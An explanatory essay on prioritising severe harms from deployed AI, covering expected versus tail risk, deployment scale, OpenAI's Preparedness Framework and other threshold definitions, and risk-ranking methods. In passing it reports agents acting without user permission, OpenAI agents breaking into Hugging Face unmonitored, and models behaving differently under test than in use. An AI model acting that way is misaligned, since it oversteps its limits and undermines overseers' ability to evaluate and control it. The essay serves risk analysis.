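# Mitigating the most severe harms of deployed AI systems

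## Average harm and severe harm

AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, write software and increasingly act for their users by browsing websites, handling email and paying for things. Most of the harm they cause is small, such as a wrong date or a bug that a programmer catches the same afternoon. A small share could be very large, as when a model helps somebody build a weapon or break into a hospital's network. Severity-focused mitigation means working on the very large harms first, even when they are rare. Developers have limited staff and computing time, and customers tolerate only so many refusals, so focusing on the most severe harms leaves less capacity to address the common ones.

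### The basic terms

A harm is damage to people or to something they value, such as lost money, an injury, a death or a leaked medical record. Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens. It depends on how serious the damage is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. By all three measures, an epidemic is more severe than a fraudulent card payment that the bank refunds. Likelihood is how probable or frequent the harm is.

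*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey guided by more than 100 experts, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A safeguard can therefore reduce either one. Salt on an icy bridge makes a crash less likely, while a seat belt makes a crash less deadly. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sells personal agents called dots that can shop on behalf of a user, who confirms every payment (Mediasat, *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents*, 2026). That check makes a wrong purchase less likely, and a cap on the agent's spending would make one less severe.

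Expected harm, or average harm, puts severity and likelihood into one number. For a single event, engineers multiply the probability by the damage, as in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook page: a 1% chance per year of a €1 million loss has an expected harm of €10,000 per year. For several possible events, one does the multiplication for each and adds up the results:

expected harm = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₃d₃ + …

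where p is the probability of an event and d the damage it does. The sum needs a common unit. Money is the usual choice, and it is an awkward one when some of the damage consists of deaths.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a founding paper of risk analysis, defined risk more broadly as a "set of triplets", each made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. Unlike the average, this list shows how the harm is spread over the scenarios. Tail risk is the part of the risk that comes from the rare, worst outcomes, at the far end (the "tail") of that spread.

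### Two systems compared

Suppose a tester takes 100 outputs from each of two AI systems and records the loss each output causes, in any unit.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with no loss | 90 | 50 |
| Outputs with a small or moderate loss | 9, with a loss of 1 each | 50, with a loss of 3 each |
| Outputs with a large loss | 1, with a loss of 100 | none |
| Total loss | 109 | 150 |
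| Average loss per output | 1.09 | 1.5 |
| Worst single loss | 100 | 3 |

On average, A does about 27% less harm than B. A is harmless nine times out of ten, while B causes harm half the time, and most users would call A the better product. But B's worst loss is 3, and A's is more than thirty times larger.

Which system is safer depends on who bears the loss. An insurer that pays for thousands of outputs and has the reserves to absorb any single loss should choose A. Someone who would be ruined by a loss of 100 should choose B, even though its average harm is higher. People disagree about whether one loss of 100 should count for more than a hundred losses of 1. Comparing systems by their average harm assumes that the two count equally.

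A second difficulty affects even those who care only about averages, because the judgment that A is safer on average depends on the frequency of the rarest event in the table, which is the hardest figure to measure. A single output accounts for 1.00 of A's average loss of 1.09. If the large loss occurred in 1.5% of outputs instead of 1%, A's average would be higher than B's. A tester who drew only 50 outputs from A would miss the large loss about 60% of the time. The tester would then estimate A's average loss at about 0.09 and conclude that A was about sixteen times safer than B.

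### Misuse and malfunction

Severe harm from an AI system can begin with a person who intends to cause harm or with a system that goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues call these malicious use and malfunction.

A model may work exactly as its makers built it and still be used maliciously. A program that finds software flaws can help engineers repair them or attackers exploit them. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The same problem arises in biology, where several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop weapons.

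Malfunctions produce results nobody wants, such as invented facts, faulty code or dangerous medical advice. They are riskier in agents, which act on their own and may finish the damage before a person can step in. OpenAI called off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, the model strayed from its instructions too often, continued without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools even where that was risky.

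Malfunctions happen during ordinary use, so a developer can think of them as a rate, such as failures per million requests. An average over ordinary requests is close to useless for measuring the danger of misuse, because a person intent on misuse chooses the request and rewords it after a refusal. A model that gives dangerous instructions in one ordinary conversation out of a million may give them every time to someone who has found the right wording.

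Some cases are mixed. In a jailbreak, a user words a prompt so as to get around the model's safeguards, and the harm needs both the user's intention and the safeguard's failure. Bengio and colleagues also list systemic risks, which arise from the wide adoption of AI across society, such as lost jobs or a decline in critical thinking. These build up without any single event that a filter could stop. (The European Union's AI Act uses the same phrase differently, for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.)

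### What deployment changes

A system that millions of people use will produce failures that its testers never saw. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Mediasat's report on an OpenAI press briefing. If each user sent just one request a week, a very conservative assumption, and one request in ten million led to a grave failure, there would be 120 grave failures a week, or about 17 a day. A developer who tested the model on 1,000 similar requests would have roughly one chance in 10,000 of seeing even one such failure.

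These proportions are realistic. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, note that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion a day, the failure in the example would occur about 100 times daily. The general rule is simple. If each request fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n requests is

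1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each request has a one in 10,000 chance of failure, a single request is almost certainly safe, but the chance of at least one failure over 10,000 requests is about 63%.

The rule also applies to misuse, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. Jones and colleagues found that a model can refuse a query on most attempts but give useful instructions for making a dangerous substance on others. A single refusal in testing is therefore weak evidence of what a thousand attempts would produce. Jones and colleagues developed a statistical method for forecasting such failures from small tests.

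Scale is one problem. Another is that real users send kinds of requests that no tester thought of. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which builds on such forecasts, acknowledges that they can be wrong when deployment includes a rare kind of input that is missing from the test set. If a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no one can predict the rare behaviour from common inputs alone, and running more of the same tests will not help.

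Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that test results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards. They cite an experiment on models trained to sound warm and empathetic. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than their counterparts to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or offering unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each, which makes their test results a poor guide to real use.

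Wide use can raise the severity of a failure as well as its frequency. OpenAI's models reach more than two million businesses, according to a company statement in The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). When many firms build on one model, they share its faults. If a hundred hospitals have unrelated errors, each can handle its own, but the same error in all of them on the same day may be a disaster. Averaging harm over individual outputs does not show this difference.

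The number of users also keeps growing. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to The Korea Times, so by December it had grown by about a third. If the failure rate and use per person had stayed the same, failures would also have risen by about a third. As its user base grows, a developer must keep lowering the failure rate to stop the number of severe incidents from rising.

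### The steps, and who takes them

A developer who puts severe harms first works through roughly the following steps.

1. Set a threshold: the developer decides what level of damage, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money, calls for special measures, and companies and laws draw this line in different places.
2. Rank the harms: staff sort the possible harms by severity and likelihood, sometimes on a grid known as a risk matrix.
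3. Estimate: analysts work out how often each grave harm would occur in wide use, from tests far smaller than that use.
4. Test: a red team, a group of people or programs that plays the adversary, searches for the most damaging thing the model can do.
5. Train: engineers teach the model to refuse the gravest requests and to avoid the gravest mistakes.
6. Filter: classifiers, which are separate models that label requests and answers as harmful or acceptable, block the dangerous ones or send them to a reviewer.
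7. Restrict access: the developer gives the most dangerous capabilities only to users it has vetted, or releases the model to small groups first.
8. Respond: after release, staff watch for misuse and failures, deal with the gravest incidents first and shut out offenders.

Developers do not always follow the listed steps in order. An incident after release may send them back to the ranking or to further training. No single step is reliable, so developers combine them, an approach safety engineers call defence-in-depth. Three safeguards that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a thousand if they fail independently, but one in ten if they all miss the same attacks. Independence is hard to establish. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, also gives up several layers at once, because they can no longer recall the model or require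 anyone to run the filters.

Developers do most of this work because they hold the model, the test results and the records of use. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 that set out how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Developers' incentives are mixed, since much of the damage from a failure falls on people other than the developer and its customers, and a firm that delays a release for more testing may fall behind one that does not.

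Businesses that build on a model decide which systems and data it can access. A firm that connects a chatbot to its payment system or to patients' records creates risks that the model's developer may never have tested, but it can also add its own checks. Outside evaluators, including auditors and independent red teams, look for risks that the developer's staff missed. They often have limited access to the model, and they cannot build a comparable one to study because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

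Governments can make voluntary steps mandatory, and a few have begun to do so. This is difficult partly because models improve from month to month while major laws take years. Bengio and colleagues also found no established way to check, before release, whether a developer is right that the remaining risk is acceptable. Liability for harm is unsettled too, because harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice and responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the firm that built the application, the organisation that deployed it and the person who used it.

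## Where the threshold for severe harm is set

Companies and legislators disagree about which harms are severe enough to call for special measures. Some set a numerical threshold, while others use a word such as "catastrophic" without giving a number. The numerical thresholds differ widely. OpenAI's main safety policy sets its threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, while California's law on advanced AI sets it at more than 50.

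### OpenAI's definition and its five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025, is the company's policy for deciding when a model needs special safeguards and when it is too dangerous to release. The revised version defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it deliberately set this threshold high so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size.

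OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria, so the size of the danger is not enough on its own. Tracking a capability means testing for it at each major release and preparing safeguards in advance.

1. Plausible: OpenAI can describe a chain of causes leading from the model's ability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI has, or can build, tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
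3. Severe: at least one plausible scenario reaches the thousands of victims or the hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way of stopping it once it has begun.

Three areas of capability meet the criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability of AI systems to speed up AI research). An engineered epidemic, for example, could kill thousands, and a person with little training could not have started one in 2021. It might take months to spread, but it can still count as irremediable because doctors may be unable to contain it by the time they recognise it.

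The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a list of "research categories", which the company studies without setting capability thresholds, even though nuclear weapons are among the most severe harms anyone can name. OpenAI explains that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting, and that fissile material is very hard to get. It still builds safeguards against requests for help with such weapons. The difficulty of getting fissile material is a good reason to think the harm unlikely, but the secrecy is not, because a danger that a company cannot measure may be as large as one it can.

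### What the High and Critical levels require

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each area it tracks. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. It reaches Critical when it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle through connected equipment without a person |
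| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by delivering a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

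In the High level for biology, a "novice" is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject, not a complete beginner.

If a model reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI requires security controls to protect it from theft during development, and safeguards against misuse before release. In cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. A model at High in self-improvement needs only security controls. A model at Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Under the framework, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard.

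OpenAI staff run automated tests on every covered model and send a report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and, if it has, whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It then makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision.

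OpenAI never attaches a number to "sufficiently minimize". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, complains that the passages on safeguards state no level of assurance and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right about the High level, where two committees could reach opposite decisions from the same test results without either breaking a rule. The duty to halt at Critical is firmer, but it ends once OpenAI itself has specified a standard.

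OpenAI may also lower its standard if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the other developer. This reasoning is based on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what other models already make possible. Strict safeguards on one model achieve less when an equivalent model without them is easily available. But if every developer reasoned this way, each could loosen its safeguards a little in response to the others and still consider itself more careful than they are.

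### The announced rewrite

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: an upcoming model, Astra, appeared to be near the Critical level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model behind the break-in, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

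Under any rule that depends on measured capability, the safeguards meant for more capable models never switch on if staff underrate a model. OpenAI's fix still depends on capability but covers more activity. The company now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by feedback) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

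The rewritten framework does not seem to have appeared by late November 2026. OpenAI's *Safety*, a running list of the company's safety posts, shows no new version between 7 October and 9 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company was still using the old levels on 5 November, rating the new model Critical after rating the previous one High. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and release, and the revised framework may take the same approach.

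The delay matters because OpenAI said in the 2025 text that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. By 1 September 2026, when OpenAI rated the model Critical in *Path to Astra*, it was describing the required safeguards in a separate post rather than in the framework, which was supposed to define them.

### Sixty deaths under eight definitions

OpenAI adopted a second threshold for legal reasons. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations in California and the European Union. The framework covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. When OpenAI published it in May 2026, the company called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and the newer document an application of it (OpenAI, 2026).

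The other large American developers have their own policies. Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and has revised it several times. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta has a Frontier AI Framework, from which OpenAI partly drew its five criteria. California passed its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) in 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's text. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

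Suppose that somebody with chemical training gets expert-level help from a model, makes a poison and kills 60 people in one attack.

| Definition | Where the line lies | Do the 60 deaths count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Yes |
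| Anthropic (2023 version) | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as examples | No, if one follows the examples |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) | Severe harm, without a number | Open to judgement |
| Meta (February 2025 version) | Catastrophic outcomes, described as large-scale and devastating, without a number | Doubtful |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident and by listed routes | Yes |
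| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Closely follows California | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Large-scale effects on health, safety, rights or society, without a number | Probably |

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured. An incident with sixty deaths and few injuries would have fallen below it, but the amendments lowered the threshold enough to cover such an incident.

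Besides the number, California's definition requires the harm to come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it escapes the control of its developer or user. If a hospital's AI system issued a wrong dosage table and 60 patients died in one night, the toll would be the same as in the poisoning, but the deaths would most likely fall outside the definition because the error fits none of these categories. The European code uses a broad description, which avoids such sharp cutoffs but leaves developers and regulators to argue about what "large-scale" means. Its duty to report serious incidents is wider and can apply to a single death.

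Legislators have a fair reason to set lower thresholds than companies. California's definition mainly triggers duties to publish a safety policy, assess risks and report incidents, which are a small burden on developers. OpenAI's definition can trigger a halt to a model's development, so one would expect its threshold to be higher.

Even so, the gap between OpenAI's two documents matters less than it appears to, because OpenAI decides when to act by what a model can do. It uses the threshold for harm to help decide which dangers to worry about. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the threshold for deaths in the Preparedness Framework is about forty times the one in the governance framework. The financial threshold is at least a hundred times as high. Yet the capability levels are nearly identical. The governance framework's second tier for biology describes the same help to the same novices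 as the Preparedness Framework's High level, and its third tier for cybersecurity repeats the Critical level almost word for word. The lower threshold for deaths has therefore not made OpenAI's biological or cyber safeguards start any earlier.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes between capability thresholds and risk thresholds, both of which a developer can set. A capability threshold specifies something a model can do, such as help a novice make a known biological weapon. A risk threshold specifies how much risk is too much. For example, it might require that a release not raise the yearly probability of an attack with more than 1,000 deaths by more than some fixed amount.

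A small calculation shows why companies find capability thresholds easier to use. Suppose that a model helps would-be attackers and that nothing else changes. The number of successful attacks it adds per year is then roughly

extra attacks = n × s × (q₁ − q₀)

where n is the number of people who try in a year, s the share of them who get past the safeguards, q₁ an attacker's chance of success with the model and q₀ the chance without it. Take invented values: ten people try, the safeguards stop nine out of ten from getting help, and the model raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. The result is 0.004 extra attacks per year, or one in 250 years. If a hundred people try instead of ten, the result is 0.04, or one in 25 years.

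A developer with a risk threshold of 0.01 extra attacks per year could release the model in the first case but would have to hold it back in the second, although the model and its safeguards are the same. The decision depends on n, the number of people in the world who want to commit mass murder and would use a chatbot to do it. No developer knows that number. Capability thresholds are based instead on the uplift, q₁ − q₀, which is hard to measure, but a company can at least run a trial in which some people have the model and others do not.

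The drawback of capability thresholds is that they leave out other factors that affect risk, such as who uses a model and how many people have access to it. A model just below the High level in the hands of a billion people might carry more risk than one just above it that fifty vetted laboratories use, yet a capability threshold classes only the second as dangerous. The threshold also stays the same when circumstances change, for instance when vaccines improve or more people start looking for ways to do harm.

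Koessler and her colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of threshold. They think risk thresholds are better justified, since risk is what people care about, but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions. They recommend that companies state how much risk they would accept, use that figure to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds from day to day. They also think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable. Aviation regulators already do this, and accept a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system only if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. They have decades of data on flights and accidents, but AI developers have nothing comparable for engineered epidemics.

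OpenAI has adopted half of this advice. When a model reaches a capability threshold, the Safety Advisory Group considers how much risk remains after the safeguards. In its governance framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", taking into account the scale and probability of harm. It gives no figure for what is acceptable, so outsiders do not know how much risk the High level should prevent and cannot tell whether it is set in the right place.

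The company leans towards caution when its measurements are uncertain. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This reduces the danger of underrating a model, but only if staff notice that they are uncertain, and in the Hugging Face case they apparently did not. Proposals to limit capabilities have meanwhile become more ambitious. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

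### Harms below the threshold

Critics of high thresholds object that much of the damage AI does will never come from a single disaster. It may build up slowly or affect one person at a time. A list of catastrophes leaves out these harms, which together could do as much damage.

Persuasion is the clearest case because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework once tracked it. The first version set a Critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The second version dropped persuasion, a change that Goldman and Kahn (2025) put in the headline of their report, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI said that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society and that the risks do not fit its criteria, but it did not say which criterion they fail.

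Mass manipulation could plausibly lead to severe harm, through a stolen election or incitement to violence. Measurement is harder, but researchers can test whether a model changes people's minds. A skilled propagandist could do similar work in 2021, though at far greater cost, and under OpenAI's wording a large fall in cost counts as new. Persuasion probably fails the remaining requirement, that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because a propaganda campaign takes weeks or months and others can expose it or answer it along the way. Failing that requirement is little indication of how many people would suffer.

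The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but says this does not release OpenAI from responsibility. This is a strong point, because bioterrorism also needs a response from society, such as vaccines and disease surveillance, and OpenAI did not drop biology for that reason. In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities for which it sets critical levels.

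European rules have since brought harmful manipulation back into OpenAI's documents. It is one of the four risks in the governance framework, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. OpenAI has tiers for the other three but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". The company argues that monitoring after release is a better defence against influence operations than testing before release. This is plausible, since a campaign consists of many messages that look harmless individually. But without a tier, no finding about a model's persuasive power can stop its release under the framework.

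Harms to individuals are easier to count. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had at least 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Cyberbullying Research Center estimates that this was more than 1.2 million people a week, with about 560,000 showing signs of psychosis or mania in their messages. OpenAI does not appear to have published newer rates. If the same rates held for the 1.2 billion weekly users ChatGPT had in December 2026, about 1.8 million people a week would have shown signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 840,000 would have shown signs of psychosis or mania.

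Most of these people may well have been in distress before they opened ChatGPT, and some of the conversations may have helped. The weekly figures cannot be added up into a yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks. But with this many people, even a small effect would matter. If ChatGPT's answers led just one in 100,000 of those 1.8 million people to die by suicide each week, 18 people would die each week and about 940 in a year. After a little over two years, the toll would pass 2,000. Nobody has measured the real rate, and ChatGPT could save lives on balance.

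Two thousand such deaths would be numerous enough to count as severe harm under the Preparedness Framework, since OpenAI's definition does not require the victims to die in one event. But they would not make suicide a tracked category. The deaths would be spread over time, and the company could change its product after the first ones, so the harm would be neither instantaneous nor irremediable. The deaths would also not meet the threshold in California's law or OpenAI's governance framework, because they do not arise from a single incident, whereas 51 deaths in one incident would meet it.

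### Whether other safety work covers them

OpenAI replies to the objection in a footnote to the Preparedness Framework, saying that the document covers only the most severe risks and that the company's wider "safety stack" deals with many lesser ones. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes this wider work, which runs from choosing training data through evaluations and red-teaming to monitoring after release. The company's handling of child sexual abuse material is strong evidence that a harm below the threshold can still get serious attention. This material does not come near any threshold of thousands of deaths, but OpenAI filters it out of the training data and reports attempts to misuse its models for it.

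There is also a good argument for dividing the work this way. A company can learn about frequent harms from complaints, usage data and court cases, and correct its product as it goes. It cannot safely learn about engineered epidemics by waiting for them to happen. OpenAI similarly says that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. On this view, the threshold identifies dangers for which trial and error is unacceptable, and harms below it are not necessarily less important.

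The strength of the reply depends on how well the other work is done. One test is ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI launched it in August 2026 while facing a string of lawsuits over the harm or deaths of young people, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). In October the non-profit Common Sense Media published an evaluation based on more than 4,000 prompts. Mint's *Is OpenAI’s ‘ChatGPT For Teens’ Unsafe?* reports that no alert reached a parent within an hour, even after a test user explicitly disclosed a crisis. Detection rates fell short of the evaluators' 95% benchmark in three categories of severe harm, and results in some areas were worse than before the teen version launched.

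The product did better at withholding dangerous material. It gave no instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning*. But it failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have. Refusing a dangerous request appears to be easier than recognising that a teenager who has asked for nothing dangerous is in trouble.

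OpenAI disputes the method. A spokesperson says in The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take hours, and that most of the testing may have ended before the controls were active. Common Sense Media answers that some of its accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no timely alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The evaluators used little more than a dozen accounts, too few to estimate how often alerts fail across millions of families. Still, if even a few of the accounts were working properly, the complete absence of prompt alerts is hard to explain by chance.

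OpenAI also says its data show more crisis hotlines appearing in under-18s' chats during the period. The total could have risen because more teenagers were using the chatbot, so the useful figure would be the share of crisis conversations in which a hotline appeared. The company's first report on teenage use has a similar gap. OpenAI says there that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day and that fewer than 2% talk to the chatbot for more than three hours at a stretch. The average describes the typical teenager, who is probably fine, but a safety team would want to know about the heavy users, and just under 2% could be a very large number of children.

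For persuasion, part of the wider work is the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, which prohibits them from manipulating political views. The company updated it in October 2026 and said that current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The Model Spec is useful, but it does not serve as a capability threshold, since OpenAI releases models that fall short of it.

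OpenAI's reply is weakest on the difference in consequences. OpenAI cannot sell a model that reaches High in biology until a committee has reviewed its safeguards, but the Preparedness Framework has no such rule for a product that overlooks suicidal teenagers. Improvements to safeguards for such users have tended to follow an injury. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that new restrictions on weapons information followed a wrongful-death lawsuit and Altman's apology for not alerting police to chat logs connected with the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. That attack killed far fewer than 50 people, so it falls below every numerical threshold in the table.

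Learning from experience is a defensible way to handle harms of this kind if developers collect and publish the data quickly. OpenAI's rates of suicidal planning among its users date from October 2025, and it has promised its first Community Safety Report for early 2027, with updates every six months after that. ChatGPT gained about 400 million weekly users during the interval.

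## Ranking harms by severity

A developer that has set a threshold still has to decide which harms on each side of it to work on first. The usual advice is to rank them by expected harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, as advising organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and to divide their effort in the same proportion. Most safety teams lack the probabilities this requires, so they use rough scores instead. Some ways of combining these scores can put the most severe harm at the bottom of the list.

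### Risk matrices and priority scores

A risk matrix is a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. A team places each harm in a cell, and the cell's label gives the harm's priority.

| | Rare | Occasional | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Medium | High | Extreme |
| Minor | Low | Low | Medium |

The grid is quick to fill in, and people without statistical training can argue about it. Its weakness is that each band covers a wide range. Suppose "serious" means 10 to 1,000 deaths, "catastrophic" means more than 1,000, and the line between "rare" and "occasional" is a 1% chance per year. A harm that would kill 12 people and has a 1.1% chance per year is rated High, and so is one that would kill 2,000 and has a 0.9% chance. The expected deaths per year are about 0.13 for the first and 18 for the second, a difference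 of more than a hundredfold.

Failure mode and effects analysis is a more detailed method, common in car and aircraft engineering. Engineers go through a system part by part and list the ways each part could fail, the effects of each failure and the checks that might catch it. They then rate each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection, where a detection rating of 10 means the existing checks would almost certainly miss it. They multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number and start with the failures that have the highest numbers.

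Here is how it might look for an AI assistant in a hospital, with invented ratings:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a fatal dose | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Books the wrong kind of appointment | 5 | 5 | 5 | 125 |
| Misspells patients' names | 2 | 9 | 3 | 54 |

A team working down from the highest product would deal with the appointments and the misspelt names before the fatal dose.

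The ratings are ranks, so their product does not measure any quantity. If a severity of 10 is a death and a severity of 5 is a wasted afternoon, the death is far more than twice as bad. If each step on the severity and occurrence scales stands for a tenfold increase, the correct way to combine the two ratings is to add them. Leaving detection aside, the fatal dose then gets 12 and the wrong appointment 10, so the expected harm from the fatal dose is a hundred times larger. Multiplying the same ratings gives 20 and 25, which reverses the order. If each step in detection also stood for a factor of ten, the sums would be 14 and 15, and the wrong appointment would rank first. The right order depends on how large an increase each step represents, which multiplying the ratings does not take into account. Multiplication can also give very different failures the same score. For example, ratings of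 10, 3 and 2 give 60, as do ratings of 1, 6 and 10.

A score that multiplies severity, occurrence and detection can mislead even a team that cares only about expected harm. The simplest remedy is to sort by severity first and use occurrence and detection to order failures that are equally severe. The American and German car industries moved in this direction in 2019, when their joint handbook replaced the product with a table that gives severity the most weight. A milder remedy keeps the product but requires either action or a written justification for every failure with a severity of 9 or 10.

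Sorting strictly by severity is crude too. A failure rated 10 that will practically never happen would rank above one rated 9 that happens every week, and staff who want funding for a project would start rating the harm it addresses a 10. A plausibility check needs to come first, such as OpenAI's requirement that staff be able to describe a chain of causes leading to the harm.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

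Some industries estimate probabilities instead of giving scores. In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers trace the sequences of events that could lead to a disaster and estimate how likely each step is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) traces the method's rise to the Apollo space programme and describes its use in nuclear power, where engineers look for sequences that end in damage to the reactor core. Suppose that a cooling pump fails once in 100 years, that its backup fails to start one time in 100, and that operators then fail to restore cooling one time in ten. If these chances are independent, the whole sequence should happen about once in 100,000 years. Engineers can also use the calculation to find which of these failures they could make less likely at the lowest cost.

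Wisakanto and colleagues have turned the method into a workbook for AI developers, evaluators and regulators. Assessors begin with aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, specialist knowledge and the tools it can use. They trace causal paths from these to harms in society, and work backwards from the harms. For each path, they choose a likelihood band and a severity band, each typically an order of magnitude wide, and write down their evidence and assumptions. The workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

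Probability bands with numerical limits are better than labels such as "rare" because assessors can multiply them and critics can dispute them, but they are still wide. If the probability of each of three events in a chain is known only to within a factor of ten, the combined probability could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. That is precise enough to distinguish a risk from one a million times smaller, but not from one five times smaller.

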